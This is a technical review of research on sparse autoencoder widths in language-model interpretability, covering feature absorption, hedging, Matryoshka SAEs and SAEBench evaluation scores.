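*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) introduces a more systematic comparison called SAE stitching, which moves latents from a wide SAE into a narrow one and measures the change in reconstruction error. The study used eight SAEs for GPT-2 small, with widths from 768 to 98,304, and two Gemma Scope SAEs. The procedure has four steps.

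1. Take a latent from the wide SAE, with decoder direction $w$, and find the most similar decoder direction $v_j$ in the narrow SAE. The measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones:

$$c = \max_j \frac{w \cdot v_j}{\lVert w \rVert\,\lVert v_j \rVert}$$

2. Class the latent as novel if $c$ is below a threshold, and otherwise as a "reconstruction latent", meaning a replacement for something the narrow SAE already has. The threshold is 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma.
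3. Add the novel latents to the narrow SAE one at a time. They bring in missing information, so the error falls, while L0 rises because more latents are active.
4. Swap in the replacements. Adding them would count the same information twice, so the matching narrow latents have to come out. Each replacement is linked to every narrow latent above the threshold, and each linked group changes places as a block.

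After all four steps, the narrow SAE has become the wide one. Checking the effect of every combination of latents would take far too long, so the method uses a similarity threshold.

Of the 1,536 latents in the wider GPT-2 SAE, 657 (43%) are novel relative to the 768-latent SAE and 879 (57%) are replacements. Adding only the novel latents to the narrow SAE lowers its error by almost 10%. One novel latent fires on the phrase "make sure", and its closest match in the narrow SAE has a similarity of only about 0.3. Both SAEs have higher error than usual on text where this latent is active, but the increase is twice as large for the narrow SAE, which has no latent for the phrase.

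Chance explains little of the share of novel latents in this case. When Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 SAEs of the same width, 94% of the latents had a match above 0.7, so only 6% would have counted as novel. Paulo and Belrose found far less agreement in Llama, but the two figures are hard to compare because the models, layers and methods differ. For wide SAEs on larger models, though, a same-width comparison seems necessary before attributing novel latents to width.

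The threshold also sorts latents imperfectly. Of the 657 novel latents, 628 lowered the error when added on their own, but so did 281 of the 879 replacements. About a third of the replacements therefore carried some information that the narrow SAE lacked. The 43% figure comes from a pair of very narrow SAEs, the smaller of which has no more latents than the activation has dimensions, so it is not a good guide to what happens between 64K and a million latents.

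### Compositions and meta-SAEs

Some replacements resemble several narrow latents at once, which ordinary splitting would not produce. Leask and colleagues explain this using coloured shapes. A small SAE might have six latents, for red, green, blue, circle, square and triangle, and represent a blue square with two of them. A larger SAE can instead have nine latents, one for each combination, and no latent for "blue" in general. It represents the blue square with only one latent, which lowers the sparsity penalty, so training favours the larger dictionary even though it contains no new information.

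Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. This meta-SAE takes 49,152 directions from a GPT-2 SAE and rebuilds each one from an average of 4 of its 2,304 "meta-latents". The direction for Albert Einstein breaks down into meta-latents for science, famous people, space, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. The direction for the Android operating system breaks down into ones for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

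Given only descriptions of the active meta-latents in a latent's breakdown, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The meta-latents also resemble the latents of an ordinary SAE of about the same width. Replacing each meta-latent's direction with the nearest one from an ordinary SAE, then retraining the encoder, made the meta-SAE only slightly less accurate. So many of the specific latents in wide SAEs seem to consist partly of directions that a narrow SAE already has.

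The meta-SAE explains only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. Some of the remaining variance may make the Einstein latent specific to Einstein rather than to famous German scientists in general. A latent in a wide SAE can share most of its direction with general concepts and still be the only one that identifies a particular person. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single width gives a complete list of indivisible concepts, and they recommend trying several widths for each task. Their study covers two language models and does not include SAEs as wide as Anthropic's.

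### Curved features

A wide SAE could also use most of its latents on a few common features. This can happen if a feature is a curved surface rather than a single direction. For example, GPT-2's activations for the names of the weekdays form a cycle. An SAE can approximate a circle with a few latents, and more latents improve the approximation because each covers a shorter arc. In a small experiment, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath found that the loss can keep falling until dozens of latents represent a single circle.

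Their paper, *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, asks when this would crowd out rarer features. The model treats training as a problem of dividing $n$ latents among features. It assumes that each latent serves one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular parts of the space. Feature $i$ occurs with frequency $p_i$ and receives $m_i$ latents, and the SAE minimises the total loss:

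$$\sum_i p_i\,L(m_i), \qquad \sum_i m_i = n$$

If every feature is a single direction, one latent is enough for each. The best dictionary of $n$ latents then has one for each of the $n$ most common features, and each added latent represents the next most common feature. This fits what Templeton and colleagues saw in Claude.

For curved features, the model assumes two power laws. Frequencies fall with rank as $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and the loss on each feature falls as $L(m) \propto m^{-\beta}$. A large $\alpha$ means that rare features are very rare, and a small $\beta$ means that a curved feature keeps rewarding extra latents for a long time. At the optimum, one more latent would reduce the loss equally wherever it went. The reduction for feature $i$ is proportional to $p_i\,m_i^{-(1+\beta)}$, and setting this equal across features gives

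$$m_i \propto i^{-\frac{1+\alpha}{1+\beta}}$$

The outcome depends on which exponent is larger:

- **If $\alpha < \beta$**, the number of features with at least one latent grows in proportion to $n$.
- **If $\beta < \alpha$**, that number grows only as $n^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$, so the share of latents that find a new feature shrinks toward zero.

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, an SAE ten times as wide finds only five times as many features, and about a third of all latents go to the most common feature. Even one curved feature can cause the problem. In a simulation where only the most common feature was curved, an SAE with 100 million latents found just 3 million features.

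Reconstruction error would not reveal the problem, because the loss follows a power law in both cases, with the smaller of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ as its exponent. The relation between frequency and width in Claude does not show which exponent is smaller either. In the theoretical model, the frequency of the rarest feature with a latent falls as $n^{-(1+\beta)}$ if $\beta$ is smaller and as $n^{-(1+\alpha)}$ if $\alpha$ is smaller. The observed rule, roughly $1/n$, would imply that the smaller exponent is close to zero, but it is consistent with either exponent being the smaller one.

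#### Evidence from real SAEs

Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs are in the bad regime. They tried to estimate $\alpha$ from how often latents fire in two Gemma Scope SAEs. Sorted by rank, the firing frequencies fall with exponents of 0.74 at a width of 16K and 0.57 at 32K, from which they estimate $\alpha$ at about 0.5 to 0.7. This estimate seems too high. They define the exponent as $1 + \alpha$, so the measured exponents would put $\alpha$ below zero and the SAEs in the good regime. In any case, splitting and tiling change how often latents fire, so their frequencies may not match those of the underlying features.

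The estimates of $\beta$ come from artificial surfaces. On hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, $\beta$ is about 0.05, and on some higher-dimensional spheres the loss keeps falling up to at least 10,000 latents. But every point on a hollow sphere is equally far from the centre, as if a feature were always present at the same strength. When the researchers let the strength vary, which they consider more realistic, the loss stopped falling after about two latents per dimension, with the SAE using one latent for each direction along each axis. They regard this as probably the strongest argument that curved features are not a serious problem in practice.

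They also looked for direct signs of tiling in Gemma Scope. Latents packed closely along a curve of few dimensions should have decoder directions nearly identical to their neighbours'. Few latents at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B fit this pattern. Some SAEs have between 10 and 100 latents with a neighbour above 0.97 in cosine similarity, but in the 262K SAE they examined, all of those neighbours were dead. An SAE for Inception-v1, a vision model, had many more near-identical pairs, which could be either tiling or plain duplicates. The check would miss tiling on surfaces of many dimensions, where even thousands of latents can lie far apart. The results are therefore evidence against dense tiling of simple curves in language models, but we can infer little from them about more complicated surfaces.

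### Redundancy and separation in 2026 measurements

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) measured duplication across more than 600 SAEs. It counts two latents in the same dictionary as redundant if their decoder directions have a cosine similarity above 0.7. In the median SAE, the quarter of latents that account for the most activation had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average latent. This compares latents within an SAE, so it doesn't show how duplication changes with width.

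The usual training loss does little to stop two latents from learning nearly the same direction. It penalizes two latents that fire on the same tokens more than a single latent, so training tends to merge them, but it adds no extra penalty if they fire on different tokens. Zhang and Wang describe such a pair in a 65K SAE for the small model Pythia 160M. One latent fires on "the" and the other mainly on possessives such as "whose". In a sample, they fired 316 and 57 times and fired together only 7 times, yet their decoder directions have a similarity of 0.74. Adding either direction to the model's activations raised the score of the same target word by a similar amount.

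Whether this pair is a duplicate or a split depends on the use. The latents detect different things, so someone probing for possessives would want them separate, but they are nearly interchangeable for steering. In a broader sample, about a fifth of the redundant pairs fired on largely separate tokens. In another 15%, one latent fired mostly on a subset of the other's tokens. That pattern is compatible with feature absorption, in which a general latent fails to fire on some of its cases because a more specific latent fires on them instead.

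*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) compares Gemma Scope 2 SAEs of three widths. Chopra fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks and found the main directions in which its activations moved. Shifting the original model's activations along these directions switches some latents on or off. For the directions that switched unusually many latents, Chopra took the ten that switched most often, and GPT-5.4-mini sorted their descriptions into seven categories. One category, "collateral", is for narrow topics unrelated to the training, such as particular people and places. The table gives the collateral category's share of the switched latents at each width.

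| Fine-tuning task | Layer | 16K | 65K | 262K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 22 | 42.5% | 26% | 12% |
| Refusing harmful requests | 22 | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| School mathematics | 22 | 37% | 33% | 15% |
| Logical inference | 22 | 30% | 20% | 30% |
| Tool use | 7 | 70% | 30% | 40% |
| Refusing harmful requests | 7 | 27% | 23% | 20% |
| School mathematics | 7 | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| Logical inference | 7 | 20% | 40% | 20% |

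At layer 22, close to the end of the model's 26 layers, the share falls with width for three of the four tasks. Pooled over all four, it drops from 39% to 14%. At layer 7 the share shows no consistent trend, and the pooled figure falls only from 33% to 28%. The fine-tuned model is the same at every width, so the drop reflects a change in how the SAE represents the update. Chopra suggests that narrow SAEs combine unrelated concepts into one latent and that wider ones separate them.

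That is plausible, but the samples are small. Each cell is based on 10 to 50 latents, and the fall from 40% to 10% for refusals is a change from four latents to one. The categories also depend on short automatic descriptions, whose quality may vary with width.

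## Feature absorption and nested dictionaries

When a wider SAE gains a latent for a special case of a general concept, the general latent often stops firing on that case. This problem, called feature absorption, makes the general latent a less reliable detector. Narrow SAEs have the opposite problem, feature hedging, in which one latent mixes several correlated concepts. Matryoshka SAEs greatly reduce absorption by training several nested dictionaries at once, but their reconstructions are slightly less accurate.

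### Why a sparsity penalty rewards absorption

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) explains the mechanism with the word "short", which always starts with S, so its activation contains two directions, $f_S$ for the first letter and $f_{\text{short}}$ for the word itself. For simplicity, we assume that both have length 1 and are perpendicular, and ignore the rest of the activation.

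Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 tokens start with S, and that 5 of those are "short". The SAE has one latent for "starts with S" and one for "short". Without absorption, the S latent would fire on all 100 tokens and the "short" latent on 5. With absorption, the S latent does not fire on "short", and the "short" latent alone adds both the S direction and the "short" direction to the reconstruction.

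| | Latents active on "short" | Latents active on other S words | Activations per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without absorption | 2 | 1 | 105 |
| With absorption | 1 | 1 | 100 |

Both versions copy the activation perfectly. In the version with absorption, the S latent keeps $f_S$ as its decoder direction, but its encoder reads along $f_S - f_{\text{short}}$. On "short" this gives

$$(f_S - f_{\text{short}}) \cdot (f_S + f_{\text{short}}) = 1 - 1 = 0$$

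so the latent is silent. The "short" latent has the value 1 and the decoder direction $f_{\text{short}} + f_S$, which is the whole activation. On any other S word, the S latent has the value 1 and the "short" latent is silent.

Chanin and colleagues turn this into a proof by letting the amount of absorption, $\delta$, vary from 0 to 1. The S latent's encoder becomes $f_S - \delta f_{\text{short}}$, and the "short" latent's decoder direction becomes $f_{\text{short}} + \delta f_S$. The copy is perfect for every $\delta$, while the average sum of the two latents' values is

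$$p_{\text{short}}\,(2-\delta) + p_{\text{other}}$$

where $p_{\text{short}}$ and $p_{\text{other}}$ are the frequencies of "short" and of all other S words. In the example, the sum falls from 0.105 to 0.100 as $\delta$ goes from 0 to 1. Reconstruction error stays at zero throughout, so even a tiny sparsity penalty favours full absorption. The proof lets the "short" latent's decoder direction grow longer, which might look like a loophole. But if every decoder direction must have length 1, the "short" latent needs a value of only $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ to write both directions, still less than the 2 that separate latents need.

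TopK SAEs have no such penalty, but absorption still lowers their reconstruction error, because each inactive latent frees one of the $k$ places for another latent. Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation with a BatchTopK SAE, a variant that fixes the average number of active latents per token instead of the number on each token.

Absorption is often partial. A single latent can only add $f_S$ and $f_{\text{short}}$ in a fixed ratio, so if the strength of the general concept varies, the general latent has to fire weakly to correct the amount of $f_S$. In one simulation, it fired at 0.22 instead of 1.00 when both concepts were at full strength, and did not fire when the general concept dropped to 0.75. Absorption can also occur when the special case does not always imply the general concept. In another simulation, the special case appeared without the general concept 5%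 of the time, and the general latent still fired at only 0.67 when both were present.

### Why more width gives more chances

A special case can absorb part of a general concept only if it has its own latent. Wider SAEs have latents for rarer concepts, as Templeton and colleagues found in Claude, so more special cases can do this.

Suppose the SAE in the example gains latents for nine more S words, each as common as "short". Ten words now have their own latents, and they make up 50 of the 100 S tokens. Without absorption, each of those 50 tokens would activate two latents, for a total of 150 activations per 1,000 tokens. With absorption there are still 100. Absorption now avoids 50 activations instead of 5, and the S latent misses half of the tokens it should detect. If every S word had its own latent, the S latent would never fire, and the concept would be split completely into latents for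 individual words.

Absorption affects probing and steering differently. A probe that relies on the S latent misses every absorbed word. Adding the S latent's decoder direction to an activation should still work, because absorption changes the latent's encoder but not its decoder direction. But switching the S latent off has no effect on words where it is already inactive, and steering with the "short" latent also pushes the model toward the letter S.

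### The first-letter experiments

To look for absorption in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues used a task with known answers. They prompted Gemma 2 2B with a few words and their first letters, followed by a new word such as "dog", for which the correct answer was "D". They encoded the activation at the new word with Gemma Scope SAEs of 16K and 65K latents. For comparison, they trained a linear probe for each letter on the full activation.

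Most letters had one or two latents that clearly matched the probe, but no SAE's latents detected first letters as well as the probes did. Latents in SAEs with a low L0 were usually correct when they fired but missed many words, and a higher L0 reduced the misses but made them fire on more wrong words. The best balance was at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. The best L0 also varied by letter, and was lowest for rare letters such as Z.

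One of the 16K SAEs at layer 3 has a latent for words that start with S. Its F1 score, which combines how many of its hits are correct with how many cases it finds, is 0.81 out of 1. The S latent doesn't fire on "short", but a latent for variants of "short" does. The "short" latent's decoder direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the S latent's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds about as much of the S direction. Switching off the "short" latent sharply lowered the model's score for "S". Switching it off had no significant effect when the researchers first removed the S component from its direction, so the model used this component to spell the word.

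They then counted such cases automatically:

1. Find the main latents for a letter with $k$-sparse probing. Start with one latent and add another only if it raises F1 by more than 0.03. This keeps ordinary splitting, such as separate latents for "L" and "l", from counting as absorption.
2. Collect the words that the linear probe classifies correctly but on which all the main latents are silent. If there are more than 200 for a letter, take a random sample of 200.
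3. Estimate how much switching off each active latent would lower the model's score for the correct letter, relative to the average score of the other letters.
4. Count the word as absorbed if one latent's effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0 and its direction has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number that the linear probe classifies correctly. It was higher in the 65K SAEs than in the 16K ones, and it rose as L0 fell. It showed no clear pattern across layers but varied widely between letters. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including ones they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B.

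The count is probably too low, because it leaves out partial absorption and cases where several latents absorb the feature together. The method also works only up to layer 17, because after that the model has moved the letter information to the position where it writes the answer. The evidence that width affects absorption is weaker than the evidence that absorption exists, because the comparison covers only two widths and the wider SAEs also had more training data. First letters may be an unusually hard case, since every word has a fixed first letter and many words share each letter. Concepts with fewer strict special cases, such as sentiment, may be absorbed less.

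Chanin and colleagues also tried to change the letter the model named. They set the correct letter's latent to zero and set another letter's latent to the value it usually has on words with that other letter. This worked better with the 16K SAEs than with the 65K SAEs, and best at an L0 of 75 to 150. Even with the best SAEs, the model's answer changed completely for some words and not at all for others. Absorption would produce this pattern, since setting a latent to zero has no effect on words where it is already zero.

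### Feature hedging in narrow dictionaries

*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that if an SAE has too few latents for all the concepts in its data, and the concepts are correlated, its latents pick up pieces of concepts that have no latent. Using a narrow SAE for general concepts, as the results above might suggest, therefore has its own drawback.

The smallest case is an SAE with one latent and two concepts, where the specific concept $f_2$ appears only together with the general concept $f_1$. In this example, $f_1$ appears alone on 30% of inputs and with $f_2$ on another 10%. If the latent points exactly along $f_1$, it reconstructs inputs with $f_1$ alone perfectly but misses $f_2$ in the others, for an average squared error of 0.10. Tilting the latent about 17 degrees toward $f_2$ lowers the average error to about 0.07, because reconstruction gets slightly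 worse when $f_1$ is alone and much better when both concepts are present. The latent with the lowest error is therefore a mixture of the two concepts.

A stronger sparsity penalty does not prevent this mixing, because $f_2$ never appears without $f_1$ and the mixed latent fires no more often than a pure one. If two concepts tend to appear together but can also appear separately, a strong enough penalty can prevent the mixing. If they tend not to appear together, the latent picks up a negative amount of the missing concept, and a stronger penalty does not help. In the simulations with correlated concepts but no strict hierarchy, an SAE with a latent for each concept learned both correctly.

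| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the pressure | sparsity | reconstruction error |
| Concepts with their own latent | both | only one |
| Relation between the concepts | one implies the other, at least usually | any correlation |
| Damage | the general latent's encoder and the specific latent's decoder | encoder and decoder of the same latent |
| Gets worse in | wider SAEs | narrower SAEs |

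To measure hedging in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE, then continued training both it and a copy without the new latents on the same 250 million tokens. If an old latent had been hedging, a new latent should take over the part that did not belong to the old one, and the old latent's decoder direction should shift along the new latent's. The hedging score is the average size of this shift, minus the value that random directions would give.

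On Gemma 2 2B, with SAE widths from 128 to 65,536 latents, hedging was far higher at widths of 4,096 and below. It fell with width but did not reach zero in any SAE. Part of the fall may come from the method, which adds 64 latents to each dictionary. This enlarges a dictionary of 128 latents by 50% but one of 65,536 by only 0.1%, so in a wider dictionary a smaller share of the old latents is likely to be related to any new one.

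In one example, the researchers added a latent to an SAE with 8,192 latents, and the new latent came to fire on links to CSS files (style sheets) in web pages. Among the original latents, the one that fires on "rel", an HTML attribute that such links use, lost the largest component along the new latent's direction. Extra width can therefore clean up existing latents as well as add new ones.

### Too few active latents

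A low L0 can cause similar mixing even when the dictionary is wide enough. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) simulated activations with five concepts, an average of two present at a time. An SAE with five latents and an L0 of 2 learned all five concepts correctly. They then started another SAE from the correct directions and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. Its latents drifted away from those directions, and four of them picked up part of the fifth concept, which was correlated with the other four.

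A larger simulation used 50 concepts with a true L0 of 11. With L0 set to 5, the trained SAE had a reconstruction error of 2.73, while an SAE with the correct directions had an error of 4.88. Comparing SAEs by reconstruction error at a fixed L0 would have favoured the wrong dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the expected error, so training moves away from it. An L0 of 5 damaged every latent. An L0 of 18 also produced mixed latents, but many others were still correct. Raising L0 from 2 to 11 during training did not fully repair the damage, but lowering it from 20 to 11 gave the correct concepts.

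Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model. In SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the best sparse-probing scores at an L0 of around 200, and they note that many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. Lower values worked better on the first-letter task, so the best L0 probably depends on the concept. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that the same L0 can be too low for some latents and too high for others.

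### What this implies for choosing a width

Making an SAE narrower reduces absorption but increases hedging, and no width in these experiments avoids both. A narrow SAE is more likely to have a general latent that fires on every instance of its concept, but the latent's decoder direction may contain pieces of other concepts. A wider SAE should give that latent a cleaner direction but make it miss more instances. If so, extra width should help more with steering along a general latent's direction than with probing for the concept. When a narrow SAE has no latent for a specific concept, only the wider SAE has one to use for probing or steering.

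L0 should be chosen separately from width. Raising L0 reduces absorption, and also reduces mixing if L0 was too low. Widening the dictionary while keeping L0 very low risks both problems, because the extra latents can represent more special cases and the low L0 makes absorption more likely.

### How a Matryoshka SAE works

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima et al., 2025) changes the training loss so that absorption no longer lowers it. Matryoshka SAEs are named after Russian nesting dolls. The paper's main SAE has 65,536 latents, and training on each batch has four steps.

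1. Mark out five nested dictionaries: the first 2,048 latents, the first 6,144, the first 14,336, the first 30,720 and all 65,536.
2. Encode the activations once and choose the active latents from the whole dictionary, as in an ordinary BatchTopK SAE.
3. Build five copies of each activation, each using only the active latents inside one nested dictionary.
4. Add up the squared errors of the five copies, and adjust the weights to reduce the total.

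In symbols, with $\mathcal{M}$ for the set of five sizes,

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2, \qquad \hat{x}_m = b_{\text{pre}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i v_i$$

plus the usual extra term that revives dead latents. The first 2,048 latents contribute to all five copies, and the last 34,816 contribute only to the final one. The early latents have to copy every activation without help from the rest, so training fills these places with concepts that reduce the error on many tokens. Rarer details go to the later latents.

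Suppose that the S latent is among the first 2,048 and the "short" latent is number 40,000. Without absorption, the first four copies of "short" lack only $f_{\text{short}}$, for a squared error of 1 each, and the fifth copy has no error, so the total is 4. If the S latent does not activate on "short", the first four copies lack both directions and the total rises to 8. Absorption still uses one fewer active latent, but it now doubles the error on that word. This discourages absorption only when the two latents are in different groups. If both were among the first 2,048, they would contribute to the same copies, and absorption would again save an active latent without adding error.

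### Results across widths

Bussmann and colleagues first looked at small SAEs for a model trained on simple children's stories. An ordinary SAE with 300 latents had a latent for female words, including "she", "girl" and names such as Lily and Sue. In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the matching latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had separate latents for Lily and Sue and still had a general latent for female words without these gaps.

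For the main comparison, they trained SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using the same data as the ordinary SAEs from SAEBench. The table shows the results at a width of 65,536 and an L0 of 40.

| Measure | BatchTopK SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |
| Absorption rate on first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |

The Matryoshka SAE leaves 30% of the variance unexplained, compared with 28% for an ordinary SAE, so its error is about 7% higher. Based on how fast Zaher and colleagues found error to fall with width in this model, making an ordinary SAE between a quarter and a little under a half smaller would raise its error by about the same amount. The effect on the language model's predictions was smaller still, and at higher L0 values the two designs were about equal. Training with five nested dictionaries took about 50% longer.

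Bussmann and colleagues also compared widths of 4K, 16K and 65K, averaging results over L0 values of 40, 80 and 160. As width grew, the Matryoshka SAEs improved or held steady on almost all measures, including absorption and several tests of probing and concept removal, while the other designs often got worse. This pattern would be expected if absorption and related problems were limiting the performance of the wider ordinary SAEs. However, the SAEs tested were much smaller than the million-latent SAEs in Gemma Scope 2, and absorption has still been tested directly only on first-letter features.

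The latents of Matryoshka SAEs also overlap less. A meta-SAE, which breaks decoder directions down into more basic ones, explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions of an ordinary SAE with 36,864 latents and 42% in those of a Matryoshka SAE of the same width. But on models trained only on board games, where researchers can check the latents against the position on the board, Matryoshka SAEs did no better than other designs and slightly worse at high L0.

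### Hedging in the early latents

The first nested dictionary is effectively a narrow SAE, so it should suffer from hedging. *Feature Hedging* therefore describes Matryoshka SAEs as having less absorption but more hedging. Hedging adds some of the special case to the general latent's encoder and absorption subtracts it, so Chanin and colleagues tried to make the two errors cancel by giving the smaller dictionaries less weight in the loss.

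Chanin and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2 2B with five nested dictionaries, from 128 to 32,768 latents, and ten random seeds per setting. Setting each dictionary's weight to about 0.75 times that of the next larger one gave better results than equal weights on sparse probing, splitting and one test of concept removal, and absorption remained low. Higher multipliers did better on another test of concept removal, and they could not fully explain why the two tests gave different results.

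Bussmann and colleagues tried a steeper reduction, with weights proportional to the number of latents that each dictionary adds, and it made absorption worse. A mild reduction therefore seems useful, but a large one makes the SAE behave like an ordinary one again. No single set of weights is likely to suit every concept, because the best weights depend on how often each special case occurs.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested Matryoshka SAEs on artificial activations built from 16,384 known concepts. The SAEs had only 4,096 latents, so hedging was unavoidable. The Matryoshka latents still detected the concepts and matched their directions better than those of other designs, although the Matryoshka SAEs explained relatively little of the variance. Their scores fell at low L0, apparently because many latents died. About two-thirds of the concepts belonged to strict hierarchies,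 which suits Matryoshka SAEs because they are designed for hierarchies. No SAE of any design recovered the concepts perfectly.

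## Separating concepts by switching latents off

To remove a concept from a model's activations, an experimenter can set the latents that represent it to zero. This removes the concept completely only if the chosen latents cover all of it, and it leaves other concepts alone only if those latents cover nothing else. Karvonen and colleagues based several SAEBench scores on this idea because steering is an easier test, in which pushing a few latents hard can change a model's output even when many other latents also carry the concept. In most SAE designs, these scores got worse as width grew, but a later audit found two of the scores unfit for comparing SAEs.

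### The SAEBench width sweep

The main comparison covers seven SAE designs at widths of 4K, 16K and 65K. Five are ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs. The other two are Gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a latent fires and how strongly, and P-annealing, which changes the form of the sparsity penalty during training. For each design and width, Karvonen and colleagues aimed for six L0 values from 20 to 640. They trained one set on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and another on layer 8 of Pythia 160M, over 200 SAEs in total. An appendix adds Gemma Scope SAEs with up to a million latents.

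Trends in reconstruction were similar for the two language models, but trends in the scores that depend on labelled concepts were not. On Pythia, for example, Matryoshka SAEs lost their advantage in removing a concept. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that such a small model represents spelling and professions too weakly for these tests, and they base their conclusions mainly on Gemma. The results below are also for Gemma.

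### Absorption, SCR, TPP and RAVEL

SAEBench scores absorption on the first-letter task. Chanin and colleagues counted each word as either absorbed or not, but SAEBench measures how much of the letter's direction comes from latents other than the main ones for that letter. Suppose that on the word "short", the main latents for S contribute 2 units along the direction of the S probe and other latents contribute 6. The score for that word is 6/(2 + 6) = 0.75. If the main latents supply all of the S direction in the activation, the score is 0. The final score is the average over all words that the probe classifies correctly.

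This version includes partial absorption and works at every layer. But its settings are loose, because any active latent with a positive component along the probe's direction counts, even one unrelated to the word.

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) tests whether switching off latents can correct a biased classifier. Take a classifier that learns to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman. It will pick up gender as well as profession. The experimenter finds the $N$ latents that matter most to a separate gender probe, sets them to zero, and tests the classifier on biographies with every combination of gender and profession. The score is

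$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{off}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{biased}}}$$

where $A_{\text{biased}}$ is the classifier's accuracy before the change, $A_{\text{off}}$ is its accuracy afterwards, and $A_{\text{clean}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained without the bias. If these are 65%, 74% and 95%, the SCR is 9/30 = 0.30. The benchmark uses four pairs of professions, with gender as the bias, and four pairs of product categories, with the sentiment of the review as the bias.

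Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses a probe for each of several classes, such as accountants, architects, attorneys, dentists and filmmakers. The experimenter switches off the $N$ latents that matter most to the dentist probe, measures how much accuracy each of the five probes loses, and subtracts the average loss of the other four from the dentist probe's loss. The TPP score is the average of this difference when each class takes a turn as the target.

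Neuronpedia's web page *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* lists benchmark results for one Gemma Scope SAE. Switching off 20 latents lowered the target probe's accuracy by 7 percentage points and the other probes' accuracy by 1 point, for a TPP of 0.06. With 500 latents, the drops were 41 and 2 points, for a TPP of 0.39. The other probes lost little accuracy in both cases, so TPP was low with 20 latents mainly because most of the target concept remained.

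RAVEL (Resolving Attribute–Value Entanglements in Language Models) changes latents instead of switching them off. In one test, the goal is to make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French. A training procedure selects a set of latents, and the experimenter copies their values from the word "Tokyo" to the word "Paris". The score is the average of how often the target fact changes as intended and how often the other facts stay the same. For comparison, a method that uses labels to learn its own directions scores 0.87.

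### What improved and what got worse

Reconstruction and automated interpretability improved with width in all seven designs. In the automated interpretability test, GPT-4o-mini describes a latent from examples of text that activate it, then uses the description to predict which of 14 new passages will activate the latent. The score is the accuracy of these predictions.

As width increased, absorption got worse in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. With a fixed number of latents switched off, SCR fell in most designs but generally rose in Matryoshka SAEs. Matryoshka SAEs beat the other designs by 30 to 40% on these two measures. These trends are averages over SAEs with an L0 between 40 and 200.

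*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) gives exact scores, each averaged over five runs of the benchmark, for two Gemma Scope SAEs from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. From 16K to 65K latents, SCR with 10 latents switched off fell from 0.287 to 0.174, while automated interpretability rose from 0.820 to 0.839 and RAVEL from 0.696 to 0.706. The two SAEs have similar sparsity, with L0s of 80 (16K) and 72 (65K) on Neuronpedia, although Chanin measured 125 for the 16K SAE in another test.

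Both gains are small. Of the 14 passages, 10 are random, so a judge who always predicted "inactive" would usually be right about 71% of the time. In a smaller version of the test, an SAE with random weights and a similar L0 scored 0.69. The useful range of scores is therefore about 0.3, and the gain of 0.019 is a small part of it. Reconstruction also has little room to improve when measured by the model's predictions, since the 16K SAE already avoids 99% of the damage caused by setting the activations to zero.

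The same trends continue up to a million latents. Karvonen and colleagues tested Gemma Scope SAEs at three layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Reconstruction and automated interpretability kept improving with width, while absorption, SCR and TPP got worse. They also tried to make the models forget dangerous biology by clamping latents to negative values. Scores on this test depended more on the layer than on the width, and were near zero at every width at the last layer tested in each model.

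Lieberum and colleagues trained the widest of these SAEs on four times as many tokens as the narrowest, so some of the decline may come from the extra training rather than from width. Karvonen and colleagues noted in a December 2024 post that absorption increases with training time.

Karvonen and colleagues avoid this problem in the SAEs they trained, because they used the same training data for every width. The wide SAEs were probably further from convergence, but if absorption increases with training, this would have lowered their measured absorption. Undertraining therefore can't easily explain why absorption was higher in the wide SAEs.

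### Is the fixed number of latents to blame?

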